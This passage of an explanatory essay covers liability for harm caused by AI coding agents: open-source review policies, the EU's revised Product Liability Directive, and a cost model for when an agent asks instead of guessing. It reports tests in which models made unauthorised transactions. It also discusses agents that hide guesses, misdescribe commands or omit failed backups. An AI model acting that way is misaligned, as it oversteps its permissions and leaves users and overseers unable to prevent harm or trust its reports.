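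Large open-source projects also hold a person responsible, but they require that person to be able to check the code. The Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants allows only humans to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it. LLVM is a widely used set of tools for building compilers, and its policy requires contributors to read and review anything an AI wrote before they ask others to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it.

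These rules apply equally to professionals and amateurs, but in practice they keep out anyone who can't understand the code they submit. Projects can enforce them because maintainers can refuse contributions. Nobody reviews the shop owner's app before it is published, so only the platform could enforce a similar rule for private apps.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. Someone harmed by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

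A manufacturer can be a person or a company, including one that has a product made and markets it under its own name. A shop owner who has an agent build a booking app and offers it to customers as part of the business could well qualify. Inexperience is no defence, because the test is how safe people are entitled to expect the product to be, whoever made it. An employed engineer is usually better protected, since the manufacturer is normally the employer. The directive doesn't cover an amateur who shares a free open-source app outside any commercial activity.

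But the directive would cover few of the losses in the shop owner's case. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. If the clean-up deleted a note about a customer's allergy and the customer then reacted to a treatment, the customer might have a claim. A wasted journey, a double charge or a leaked list of bookings wouldn't be enough, though the customer might have a remedy against the shop under contract or data-protection law.

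The agent is software too, so its maker could be liable for a defect in it. If a defective agent destroyed a hobbyist's family photos, the hobbyist might have a claim, but the shop might not have one for its booking records, because they are professional data. It is less clear whether an agent's maker is also liable for defects in the apps the agent writes. The directive covers makers of defective components, but a tool that wrote the code and is no longer part of the product may not count as a component. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

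In such cases, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court can presume that the product was defective. A list of the agent's guesses could help an owner show where a fault came from, but it could also show that the agent had warned the owner.

| Source of the rule | A professional | An amateur who publishes an app |
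|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 terms | Has to check the output, and usually can | Has to check the output, and often can't |
| Linux and LLVM policies | May submit AI-written code after reviewing it | May do the same, but only with enough skill to review it |
| EU directive | The employer is usually the manufacturer | May be the manufacturer if the app is part of a business, but not if it is free, open-source and non-commercial |

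### Guess less, or make the toolmaker answer?

One conclusion is that an agent should guess less for people who can't check its work. If the owner has to answer to the 31 customers, the owner should make the decision. This fits how contracts and project policies already work. It also gives the agent a clear instruction to leave alone whatever it can't explain to the person who will answer for it.

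However, an agent that guesses less may just ask for more approvals, and an approval is weak evidence of a decision, even from a professional. If the agent asks the owner to confirm a command they can't read, the blame shifts to the owner, but the agent still made the decision. The agent also can't avoid some guesses, such as who can read the bookings when the owner hasn't thought about it.

The alternative is to move more responsibility to the companies that build the tools. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. The shop owner is hardly ever that person when an access rule or a missing backup causes the loss. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant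 tests, and in 7.4% after OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to stop for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra made them in 6.8% without the policy. Users could not have achieved these reductions by reading prompts more carefully.

The usual objection to holding companies liable is that their agents would ask too often. In the cost model, the agent should ask when the burden of an interruption is smaller than the loss it prevents (A < aG). A company that paid for all the harm and didn't care about interruptions would have its agent ask whenever an answer could help at all, even about a trial app with twenty invented customers. A company that loses customers over interruptions but pays for none of the harm would have its agent always guess.

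Partial liability can be enough to change that. Suppose an interruption hurts the company as much as it hurts the user, because annoyed users leave, but the company bears only a share s of the harm from a wrong guess. Its agent should then ask when A < s × aG. With these invented numbers, a share of about 1.2% is enough to make asking worthwhile for the novice on a live system, and about 3.5% for the engineer. In the prototypes, guessing was already better, so even a share of 100% wouldn't change the agent's behaviour.

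Only the owner can say whether customers who book by phone belong on the list, so it would be unfair to make OpenAI or Anthropic pay when an owner answers that question wrongly. A vendor also shouldn't pay for the damage when an engineer reads an accurate warning and runs the command anyway. The vendor has a much weaker excuse if its agent hid a guess, described a command inaccurately or didn't mention that a backup had failed, because the user then had no chance to prevent the harm. If vendors were liable mainly for those failures, they could protect themselves by making their agents report more, without making them refuse more work. The hosting platform could also carry part of the responsibility, since it decides whether a deleted database stays recoverable for two days or disappears at once.
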